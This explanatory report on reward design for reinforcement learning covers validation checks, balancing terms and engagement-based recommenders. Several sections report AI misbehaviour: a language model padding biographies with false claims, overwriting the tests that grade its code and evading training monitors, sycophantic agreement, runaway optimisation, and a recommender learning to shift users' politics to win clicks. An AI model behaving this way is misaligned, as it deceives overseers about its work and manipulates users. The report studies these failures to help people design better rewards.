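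The third check asks how much risk the reward will tolerate. The designer takes a bad outcome A, a safe one B and a good one C, and finds the probability p of the good outcome at which gambling and playing safe score the same:

G(B) = p·G(C) + (1 − p)·G(A)

Here G is the undiscounted return, A is a crash, B is staying parked and C is a completed trip. Under all nine driving rewards, a car could crash more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, on a rough estimate of the teenager's risk, and still have a higher expected return than a parked car. Even under the strictest reward, it could crash about 2,000 times as often as the teenager.

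When the shop offers 10 off, it risks giving the discount to a shopper who would have bought anyway. An unnecessary discount loses 10 of margin, while a sale won by the discount brings in 30. If p is the share of discount users who would not otherwise have bought, the offer breaks even under the margin reward when 30p = 10(1 − p), which gives p = 1/4. Under the revenue reward, a sale won is worth 90, so the break-even share falls to 1/10, and under the sales reward any share above zero is enough. Including the later loss of 3 per sale raises the margin reward's break-even share to 0.325. In the table of discounts, 40 of the 140 buyers at 10 off are new, or 29 per cent, which is enough for the margin reward but too few once the later loss is included. A sales manager could tell the designer whether "one in four" sounds right, even with no interest in reward weights.

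One objection to realistic penalties is that a heavy crash penalty may teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers self-driving cars, found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards. However, it describes some of the checks, particularly the search for behaviour that the reward encourages by accident, as impractical to do by hand in a field as complex as driving. The same would be true of a shop that sets personal prices on 50,000 products, because its designer could check a sample of outcomes but not tabulate them all.

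### What goes wrong with trial and error

Most designers write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. Eight teams that had published driving papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied the consequences in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

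Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the true scores that resulted. They then changed one setting of the learning method, such as the discount factor, and ranked them again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward did well with a discount factor of 0.8 and very badly with 0.99. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect in a smaller test of 107 rewards, although the rankings from one pair of algorithms correlated somewhat better, at 0.25. So an engineer who tunes a reward until it works may have tuned it to one algorithm and its settings, and a routine software upgrade could undo the result.

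Next, they gave 30 people an hour to write a reward for this world and choose an algorithm. Most were graduate students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Sixteen wrote a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite corners. Twenty-two people had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that performed much better with at least one standard algorithm.

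The most common cause of the failures was that people judged each situation separately and forgot that the agent adds the rewards up. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1), being both was worst (−1), and being hungry without being thirsty was tolerable (0.3). Each number seems sensible, but under this reward the best policy was to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 on every step.

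The shop's designer could easily make the same mistake. A full-price sale is the best outcome, so it scores 1. A sale at 10 off scores 0.9, a sale at 20 off scores 0.8, and so on, while no sale scores 0. These scores rank the outcomes correctly, but they equal revenue divided by 100, so the agent will offer 30 off.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward, a fixed statement of the task and a training signal that the engineer may adjust. For the shop, the fixed version would be margin minus the later loss, and the engineer would use it to judge every candidate agent, whatever reward the agent was trained on. Knox and colleagues allow changes to the fixed version when the designer learns something new about what the company wants from an agent's behaviour.

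All this evidence comes from one grid world with a known true score. Companies rarely have such a score, so their mistakes are harder to detect. It is also unknown how often professionals make these mistakes when they have more time and a real product.

### Treating the reward as evidence

If designers tend to write rewards that suit only the situations they had in mind, an agent could take this into account. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the true objective. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to favour dirt paths over grass. She never considers lava, so her reward gives no useful guidance about it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through. But a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour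 on the maps she considered, so her choice gives no reason to think she was indifferent to lava.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the situations they are thinking about:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true reward earned by the behaviour that the written reward would produce in those situations, and β represents how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one. The agent samples plausible rewards and picks the plan with the best worst-case result among them.

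Suppose the shop's designer wrote the margin reward for a branch at an airport, where customers seldom return. Discounts there lose little later business, so "margin" and "margin less the later loss" lead to the same discounts. The company then installs the agent in a neighbourhood branch. A literal agent offers 10 off. A cautious agent offers no discount, because 10 off earns 4,200 if the objective is margin but 3,780 if it is margin less the later loss, while no discount earns 4,000 under both. If margin was the whole objective, the cautious agent earns the shop 200 less than the literal one.

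Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps with lava covering 5 per cent of the ground. The robot reliably avoided lava in the simplest versions, including one where lava looked like the target to one of its two sensors. It also did well when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, as long as the engineer's reward was a simple function of those readings. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could recognise only dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

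The method also has drawbacks. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The calculation requires solving many planning problems, and the method works only if the possible rewards the agent considers include something close to the true one. In a follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each situation, and the method infers a common objective from them. The shop's designer might write one reward for the airport branch and another for the neighbourhood branch, without needing a single formula that suits both.

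A company can use this idea without running the calculation. If the designer records which products, customers and seasons the reward was written for, a colleague who wants to use the agent elsewhere will know when to repeat the four steps.

### Meta's advertising-text model

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a commercial system trained largely on one metric. Meta's Text Generation tool offers advertisers reworded versions of their own text. The researchers, all current or former Meta employees, trained a language model called AdLlama to suggest wording that attracts more clicks. They explain that the usual goal is purchases, but they used the click-through rate (clicks per view) as a proxy because purchases are rare, which makes the purchase rate a much noisier measure.

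To build the reward, AdLlama's developers took about seven million pairs of past advertisements that were identical except for the text, and trained a second model to predict which advertisement in each pair had the higher click-through rate. It was right on about 57 per cent of new pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. AdLlama then learned to write text that scored well with this model, with penalties for length and for straying from the original language model. Eventually, the score kept rising but the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The developers attributed this to over-optimisation, and chose an earlier version using a separately trained scoring model and a small number of human ratings.

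Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 US advertisers over ten weeks in early 2024. About half received AdLlama, and the rest received a model that only imitated selected advertisements. The click-through rate was roughly 3.3 per cent with AdLlama and 3.1 per cent with the other model. This is a relative gain of 6.7 per cent, although given the reported standard error, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 per cent. Advertisers given AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more versions of their text, so they seem to have liked its suggestions. They could reject or edit any suggestion, a safeguard that a fully automatic system would lack.

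Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they report no purchases, sales or profits. They also acknowledge that the model does not account for creativity, advertisers' instructions about tone, or the variety of advertisements that Facebook users see. A perfect optimiser of clicks would attract people even if they were never going to buy. If the share of clickers who made a purchase fell by just over 6 per cent, the whole gain would disappear, and readers can't tell from the published results whether it did. The obvious check would be to count purchases by the same advertisers' customers, but purchases are so rare that even a test of this size might have been too small to tell.

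## Adding costs, limits and targets that balance the reward

A designer who finds an omission in a reward can correct it by adding a *balancing term*, which is a cost, limit or target that stops the reward from rising when the agent produces more of the rewarded quantity than is useful. The four common methods require the designer to know different things. In the table, x is the rewarded quantity, such as opened messages, and c is the harm that comes with it.

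| Method | Formula | When to choose it | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cost | x − λc | The company can put a price on the harm | The price is too low or out of date |
| Hard constraint | Maximise x while c ≤ d | Some level of harm is unacceptable, or nobody can price it | The agent uses up the whole allowance |
| Flattening reward | min(x, K) or log(1 + x) | Later units are worth less than early ones | Nothing makes the agent stop |
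| Target level | −(x − x*)² | Too little and too much both do harm | The target is wrong |

### Charging for the harm

The shop's notifications are again the example, this time with new invented figures. The agent chooses how many messages to send each week, from one to six, and sends every customer the same number.

| Messages a week | Opens per customer | Customers who unsubscribe that week | Opens, less 20 per lost subscriber |
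|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.2% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1% | **0.70** |
| 5 | 1.00 | 2% | 0.60 |
| 6 | **1.05** | 4% | 0.25 |

An agent rewarded for opens alone sends six messages. At that rate, the shop would lose 88 per cent of its subscribers within a year. If the reward subtracts 20 opens for each lost subscriber, the agent sends four, because a fifth message would add 0.10 opens but increase the penalty by 0.20.

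As with the daily messages in the first example, a charge that is too small doesn't change how many messages the agent sends. The sixth message adds 0.05 opens and drives away another 2 per cent of customers, so the agent keeps sending it until the charge reaches 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 opens per lost customer. The same calculation for the other rows shows that the agent sends five messages for charges between 2.5 and 10, four up to 30, three up to about 67 and two up to 250.

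The shop can estimate the right charge from the number of opens it loses when a subscriber leaves. At 0.9 opens a week, a charge of 20 covers about 22 weeks. If the typical subscriber would have stayed another year, the charge should be about 47, and the agent should send three messages.

A correct charge can also go out of date. Suppose the shop charges the agent 40 for each lost subscriber, and the agent sends three messages. Better subject lines then raise opens by 50% at every volume, so the agent sends four messages and twice as many people unsubscribe. Each lost subscriber would now have opened 50% more messages, so the charge should have risen to 60, which would have kept the agent at three messages.

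Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published a simple way to derive a charge. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. An agent that earned a point for each acceptance and lost nothing for a rejection would show every guess it had, however unlikely, and wrong guesses distract people. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post written with two colleagues, gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

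0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing it therefore has a positive expected reward only when p is above one in four. For any other break-even rate b, the designer can set the reward for an acceptance at 1 − b and the penalty for a rejection at b. People who know the product can then choose a break-even rate they understand, and that rate determines the reward and penalty.

The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If both changes are relative and traffic was the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the model mostly dropped suggestions that programmers would have rejected. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error, and they do not separate the effect of the reward from other differences between the models.

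Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of each suggestion. Under the simple version, an agent could do well by offering only short, obvious completions. Cursor has since also used live feedback to train Composer, its coding agent.

### Setting a limit

The shop may not know what a subscriber is worth but still be sure that it can't afford to lose more than 0.5 per cent of them a week. It then wants as many opens as possible within that limit:

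maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the number of opens expected under policy π, J_C(π) is the expected share of customers who unsubscribe, and d is 0.5 per cent. The table gives the answer at once: three messages. A real agent chooses among far too many policies to tabulate, and ordinary reinforcement learning accepts only a single reward, so engineers build the limit into the reward with an expression called the Lagrangian:

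L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where λ ≥ 0

We can see why this represents a limit by imagining an opponent who looks at the policy and then picks the penalty weight λ that makes L as low as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can keep lowering L by raising λ. If the policy keeps within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J_R(π). The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the most opens among those that respect the limit.

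In practice, the algorithm alternates between the two players. While λ is fixed, the agent trains on an ordinary reward, opens less λ for each lost subscriber. The algorithm then measures how many people unsubscribed and adjusts the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The weight rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The step size η determines how fast. In this example, η is 8 opens for each percentage point over the limit. The weight starts at 0, so the agent sends six messages and 4 per cent of customers leave, which is 3.5 points over the limit. The weight rises to 28, the agent cuts back to four messages, and 1 per cent leave. That is still half a point over, so the weight rises to 32. The agent now sends three messages, exactly meets the limit, and the weight stops changing.

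Relaxing the limit to 1 per cent would gain 0.15 opens per customer, or 30 for each extra subscriber lost. Tightening it to 0.2 per cent would lose 0.20 opens per customer, or about 67 for each subscriber saved. Any charge between 30 and about 67 opens per lost subscriber would therefore have led to the same choice, so the shop has implicitly valued a subscriber within that range. A manager who values a subscriber at 20 opens should relax the limit, and one who values a subscriber at 100 should tighten it.

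A limit has an advantage over a fixed charge when the rewarded quantity may grow. When subject lines improved, the agent with a fixed charge of 40 sent a fourth message, but under the limit it would have stayed at three. But the agent gains nothing by reducing harm below the limit. Two policies within the limit that earn the same number of opens receive the same reward, even if one loses 0.5 per cent of customers and the other loses 0.1 per cent.

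The limit also applies only to an average. If the shop sets it at 0.6 per cent, no fixed number of messages meets it exactly. The weight fluctuates around 30, and the agent sends three messages about 80 per cent of the time and four the rest of the time. That is harmless here, but an average can also hide a badly treated group. If a quarter of the shop's customers were leaving at 2 per cent a week and nobody else left, the shop would still meet a limit of 0.5 per cent. Separate limits for new and old customers would prevent this.

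The agent can also break the limit while the weight is still rising, as it did in the example. If it learns from live customers, these early violations cause real losses, so the engineer should start with a high weight and let it fall.

Limits are harder to apply when there are several of them and the harms are rare. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that was meant to maximise watch time while keeping likes, comments, shares and other responses above set levels. Every view produces some watch time, but in the public dataset the paper uses, viewers liked 1.6 per cent of videos, commented on 0.24 per cent and marked 0.048 per cent as hated. A single model that estimates the weighted total of these signals mostly learns about watch time, because the other signals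 are sparse.

Cai and colleagues tested this on the recorded data against a baseline policy that imitated the original recommendations. A standard Lagrangian method with one such model raised estimated watch time by 1.7 per cent but raised "hate" responses by 28 per cent, even though the reward included them. When each type of response had its own model, hate responses fell to 8 per cent below the baseline. Adding limits also makes tuning slower, because each limit adds another weight to find and engineers need a long training run to test each combination of weights.

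The researchers first trained one policy for each of the other responses, then trained a policy for watch time that had to stay close to those policies. Designers still have to tune how close it must stay. In the recorded data, viewers interacted less when this constraint was very weak or very strong.

In the live test, Cai and colleagues used a single policy for all interactions in the first stage. The table compares three new policies with the platform's existing ranking model.

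| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time plus weighted interactions | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
| Interactions only | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
| Two-stage method | +0.38% | +3.38% | +1.73% | −0.62% |

On this platform, a change of 0.1 per cent in watch time or 1 per cent in interactions is statistically significant. The two-stage method did better than the weighted sum in every column, and the company adopted it. Comments fell under all three policies, but only the weighted sum's fall was statistically significant. Cai and colleagues attribute the falls to a natural trade-off between watching and commenting.

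The design of the reward may also have contributed, because it recorded only whether a viewer had interacted at all, so an extra share could make up for a lost comment. The problem was first formulated with hard limits, but the final method only keeps the policy close to other policies that do well on interactions, so it does not guarantee a minimum number of comments. Each test lasted one day, which is too short to show whether viewers were more likely to stay with the app.

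### Making the reward level off

A designer can also reduce the reward for each extra unit. A cap, min(x, K), gives no further reward beyond K. With a logarithm, log(1 + x), each extra unit adds less reward than the one before, but always adds some.

Neither a cap nor a logarithm is enough for the shop. If the reward stops rising at 0.75 opens a week, then three, four, five and six messages all earn 0.75, and the agent may settle on any of them. If the reward is the logarithm of opens, six messages still score highest. Flattening the reward makes the last gains small, but the agent also needs a penalty that outweighs them. With the cap, a penalty of just 1 open per lost subscriber is enough to make the agent send three messages, whereas without the cap the penalty must be at least 30.

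Flattening is more useful for spreading effort. Suppose the shop can send one more message, either to a keen customer, whose weekly opens would rise from 4 to 5, or to a neglected one, whose opens would rise from 0 to 0.8. Messaging the keen customer adds more to a plain count, but with the logarithm, messaging the neglected one adds more, at 0.59 against 0.18.

The designer has to set the cap within the range where the harm occurs. If the shop caps opens at 2 a week, the agent never reaches the cap, so it has no effect. A cap of 0.3 is too low, because the agent stops improving after the first message.

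### Aiming for a target

For some quantities, both too little and too much do harm. A room can be too cold or too hot, and a warehouse too empty or too full. Alibaba's inventory agent handles this with two opposing penalties, one for empty shelves and one for unsold goods. The alternative is to name the best level, x*, and penalise the distance from it. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives a general form of this reward, taken from a model of how animals regulate needs such as hunger. For a single quantity, it amounts to

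maximise −E|G − x*|^q, with q ≥ 1

where G is the total the agent accumulates and E is the average over possible outcomes. The formula averages the misses, which is different from measuring how far the average misses. For example, a shop that sends no messages one week and six the next averages three a week, but it misses a target of three by three messages every time. The exponent q sets how much worse a large miss is than a small one. With q = 2, missing by four messages is as bad as missing by one message sixteen times. The agent also has to keep track of how far it still is from the target, because the best next action depends on it.

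A target for the number of messages leaves open which messages to send and to whom, so it usually needs a second term. The agent that Facebook trained on its Horizon platform to send push notifications combines a cost with a target. Its reward counts people's interactions and activity and subtracts a charge for each notification. From this, the agent learns Q(send) and Q(drop), the long-run rewards it expects from sending a notification and from dropping it. It sends when

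sigmoid(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when the two values are equal. A controller then adjusts the threshold to keep the proportions of sent and dropped notifications close to those of the previous system. This kind of controller, also used to regulate heating, responds to how large the error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

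Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 has the same effect on a decision as requiring an extra 0.41 of expected reward before sending. The controller therefore works like a penalty on each send that rises when the agent sends too much. Unlike the penalty weight for an upper limit, it also encourages more sending when volume falls too low.

Gauci and colleagues call the controller an "implementation trick" and report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions. The previous system had scored each notification by its predicted clicks and interactions, so it missed effects that appeared later or that nobody could trace to one notification. Holding the volume steady also makes the comparison fairer, because the new agent can't do better just by sending more. But the old volume becomes the target, so if the previous system sent too many notifications, the new one will too.

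Some researchers have suggested that target rewards are safer because an agent can collect only so much from them, which should leave little to gain from cheating. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with agents in a small grid world that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. As well as a reward for reaching the goal, each agent had three growing "needs": to see new views, pick things up and open doors. It earned reward at each step by reducing them:

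reward = D before the step − D after it, where D is the sum of the squared needs

Over an attempt, these rewards sum to D at the start minus D at the end, because the intermediate values cancel. Each need began at 0.5, so no agent could earn more than 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 from them. Metoyer later calculated that each of 200 sampled layouts had at least one route to the goal that earned more than 0.75 in total.

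Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all their needs to zero. Across the same 80 training runs, 71 agents learned the task without this action and only 2 learned it when the action was available. The reward still favoured solving the task, since the best policy would have used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal. But the learning algorithm failed to find that policy, and the trained agents behaved almost at random. In one set of runs, subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each reset let every agent learn the task again. With a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 agents learned it. Metoyer used one common learning algorithm and simple games, so the right penalty elsewhere could be quite different.

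Language models can have trouble with targets even when they see the reward. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Gupta gave models simulated tasks such as keeping one or several quantities at target and balancing goals with diminishing returns. At every step, the models received the current state and their reward as text, including the penalty for overshooting. They often began well and later failed in consistent ways, long before their context windows were full. *BioBlue* (2025), the preprint of this work, reports that the models gradually drifted towards maximising a single measure without limit, especially when there were several objectives.

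These tests measure how a model acts on a reward described in writing, and training a model on the same reward might produce different behaviour. But many companies now give language models written goals. A company that tells an agent to keep stock near 100 units should test it over many rounds, because meeting the target in the first week does not show that the agent will keep meeting it.

### When a good total hides a bad result

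A reward can include every important term and still fail, because in a sum a large gain in one term can pay for a loss in another. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. Other language models split each biography into factual claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The reward had three main parts, each between 0 and 1:

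- detail: the number of claims divided by 15, up to a maximum of 1
- correctness: the share of claims that Wikipedia supports
- quality: a score from a language model acting as judge

The reward also penalised very simple sentences. One version weighted the three parts of the reward equally, while the other gave detail double weight. Wong and colleagues consider the double weight a plausible choice because the model wrote fairly short biographies under equal weights.

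The table gives average scores on new biographies. The last three columns combine the averages in different ways and leave out the penalty for simple sentences.

| Model | Detail | Correctness | Quality | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.40 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Detail doubled | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.46 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
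| Detail doubled, best judge as monitor | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.27 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Detail doubled, best probe as monitor | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.36 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

When detail counted double, the model filled its biographies with exact dates, institutions and award years that sounded plausible but were mostly false. Detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, and correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Yet this model has the highest total in the table even with equal weights, so anyone who compared only totals would have picked it. The equal-weights reward therefore also favours detailed but false biographies, although the model trained on it didn't learn to score higher that way.

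For example, one biography might make a single true claim, and another might add fourteen false ones. The first scores 1 for correctness and 1/15 for detail, while the second scores 1/15 for correctness and 1 for detail. With equal weights, both total 1.07. With detail doubled, the first scores 1.13 and the second 2.07. The cap of 15 claims is a flattening reward, but it didn't help because false claims kept raising the score until the biography reached the cap.

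Using the minimum gives each biography the score of its weakest part, so a high detail score can't make up for low correctness. In the table, this puts the padded biographies last. But it can encourage a little padding. A biography with five claims, all true, has a detail score of 0.33, which is also its minimum. Adding three false claims raises detail to 0.53 and lowers correctness only to 0.63, so the minimum rises to 0.53.

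A product penalises imbalance less abruptly. If k of a biography's n claims are true, correctness times detail is

(k/n) × (n/15) = k/15

as long as n is no more than 15. The product therefore counts true claims. False ones earn nothing, but they cost nothing either, and only the quality score discourages them. Both methods can also slow learning. With a minimum, the agent gets no credit for improving anything but the weakest part, and with a product, one score near zero hides progress on the others. Wong and colleagues trained no model on either, so the table shows only how these formulas would rank the models that they did train.

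A more direct method would be a hard constraint requiring nine in ten claims to be true, however detailed the biography. The untrained model gets fewer than one in four right, so the designer would have to raise the requirement in stages or let a penalty weight rise as in the shop example.

Wong and colleagues kept the faulty reward and added a monitor, which flagged suspect biographies during training and reduced the model's reward for them. One type of monitor was a language model judge, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. The first version of each failed, and detail still reached 0.93. They then used a more capable judge, made it flag more biographies and replaced some difficult subjects with easier ones. This stopped the padding, but correctness reached only 0.32. Correcting the weight would have worked better, since the model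 trained on equal weights without a monitor reached 0.49.

The improved probe removed suspect biographies from training instead of penalising them, but it made little difference. It caught 68 per cent of the bad examples in the data used to prepare it, but only about 30 per cent of those that appeared during training.

The monitors did better on a medical task, in which the model earned half marks for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. (ChatGPT's April 2025 update similarly tended to agree with users.) With the same kinds of improvement, both the judge and the probe reduced agreement with mistaken diagnoses to the level of a model trained without the half marks.

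In a programming task, the model could cheat by overwriting the tests that graded its code, and it also learned to evade the monitors. When a judge monitored the answers, the share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 per cent, and the judge was slightly worse at detecting cheating in those answers. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time and made their mistakes at random. These worked at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training, because the model could not learn a pattern in random mistakes. A monitor's score is a proxy, so a designer who adds it to the reward has to check whether it stays accurate when the model is trained against it.

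## Rewards based on clicks, watch time and approval

Many commercial rewards count customers' reactions, such as clicks, minutes watched or a thumbs-up. An agent can get the same increase in reward by serving customers better, exploiting their momentary impulses or changing what they want.

Suppose a video app rewards its agent for watch time, and one customer watches for 30 minutes an evening. The agent could raise that to 45 minutes in three ways.

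| What the agent recommends | Minutes watched | Does she say she wants such videos? | Would she have said so a month earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better cooking videos | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| Clips that break off at the exciting moment | 45 | No | No |
| Football transfer gossip, daily, until she follows it closely | 45 | Yes | No |

A penalty for each minute watched, like Horizon's penalty for each notification, would discourage the cooking videos as much as the clips. A survey would show that she doesn't want the clips she watches, but it wouldn't detect a problem with the gossip, because she would already want it by the time she was asked. Comparing her answers with earlier ones would show that her preferences had changed, but not whether the change was bad for her. An agent could introduce her to opera in the same way, and she might be grateful.

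### YouTube's recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that picks candidate videos for YouTube's homepage and for the panel beside a playing video. The agent chooses from millions of videos, but a separate model ranks its suggestions alongside those of other selectors.

Chen and colleagues give few details of the reward. A recommended video gets no reward if the viewer doesn't click it. Otherwise, the reward reflects "different user activities". The agent adds up these rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours. The researchers judge their experiments mainly by watch time and describe the overall aim as each user's long-term satisfaction.

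The agent learns from logs of what earlier recommenders showed, so it sees reactions only to videos that those recommenders chose. Without a correction, it favours whatever they showed most. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and a log in which the worst items appear most often. By their formula, an uncorrected learner picks the best item only 4.5 per cent of the time and averages 5.5 points. The correction multiplies the weight of each logged choice by

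π(a|s) / β(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the new policy's probability of choosing video a in state s, and β(a|s) is the probability that the old recommenders would have chosen it. Videos that the old recommenders neglected then count for more, and in the simulation the learner settles on the best item.

On YouTube itself, this correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most frequently suggested videos. Viewers watched 0.53 per cent more videos, but their total watch time did not change significantly.

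The next correction accounted for viewers seeing many recommendations at once. It multiplies the weight again, by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of videos the agent draws for its list and π is the video's chance of being picked on each draw. YouTube used K = 16. If a video has a 1 per cent chance on each draw, the multiplier is about 14. At 20 per cent, the video is 97 per cent certain to make the list, and the multiplier falls to about 0.6. The agent therefore stops favouring one video and improves the rest of the list. The correction raised watch time by 0.85 per cent and reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16 per cent.

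Chen and colleagues regard both results as improvements for viewers. They concluded that "users are indeed getting more enjoyment" when people watched more videos in about the same time, and that the page as a whole had improved when people watched for longer but viewed slightly fewer videos. Either conclusion may be right, but clips that viewers later regretted watching could produce the same figures, and the paper contains no survey that would distinguish enjoyment from regret.

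The old and new agents also had the same reward in every experiment, so the 0.85 per cent is evidence for a better learning method but does not test whether the reward was good. The experiments lasted only days, which is too short to show whether viewers stayed with YouTube for longer. Rawat points out that they also do not show whether planning ahead contributed to the gains.

### What people click and what they say they want

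In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they wanted what a platform showed them. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed, shuffled the two sets together, and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

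Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. It was not a reinforcement learning agent and did not plan how one tweet would affect a user's later behaviour. The study is therefore evidence about engagement as a goal, but a reinforcement learning agent with the same goal could do better or worse.

The table compares the ranked timeline with the latest-first one. The unit is the standard deviation of answers in the latest-first timeline, a measure of how widely they varied.

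| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. For political tweets, they preferred the latest-first timeline, although Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked one. All the differences were statistically significant, but most were small.

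Readers of the ranked timeline reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected them to be happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. A ranking that provokes strong feelings of every kind can score well on engagement, even if nobody intended it to provoke them.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, which covers tweets from January and early February 2023, found that Twitter’s ranking reduced the visibility of tweets without likes by about 88 per cent. Some of these tweets may have had no likes because so few people saw them, which is much the same circularity that YouTube had to correct for.

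Milli and colleagues then ranked the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated by how much that person wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This timeline contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. It kept about as many attacks on the other side. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more of their own side. Ranking by what people say they want may miss something the designer cares about, just as ranking by clicks does.

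The pool of tweets was small, and about half of them had been selected for engagement, so a platform choosing from thousands of tweets might get different results. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

### When the agent changes what people want

Rewarding engagement gives an agent an incentive to influence users' preferences if its recommendations change users and its training counts their later reactions. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes a small simulation that meets both conditions.

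Kasirzadeh and Evans's agent recommends 30 political posts to one user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earns a point for each click. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking either of the others. Each post from the opposing side makes such users more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 per cent. The researchers based this effect on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

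The agent learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing users. It used roughly the first quarter of the posts to identify their political side. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. For the rest, it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists mostly centrist posts. It used the same strategies with four kinds of user that were not included in its training.

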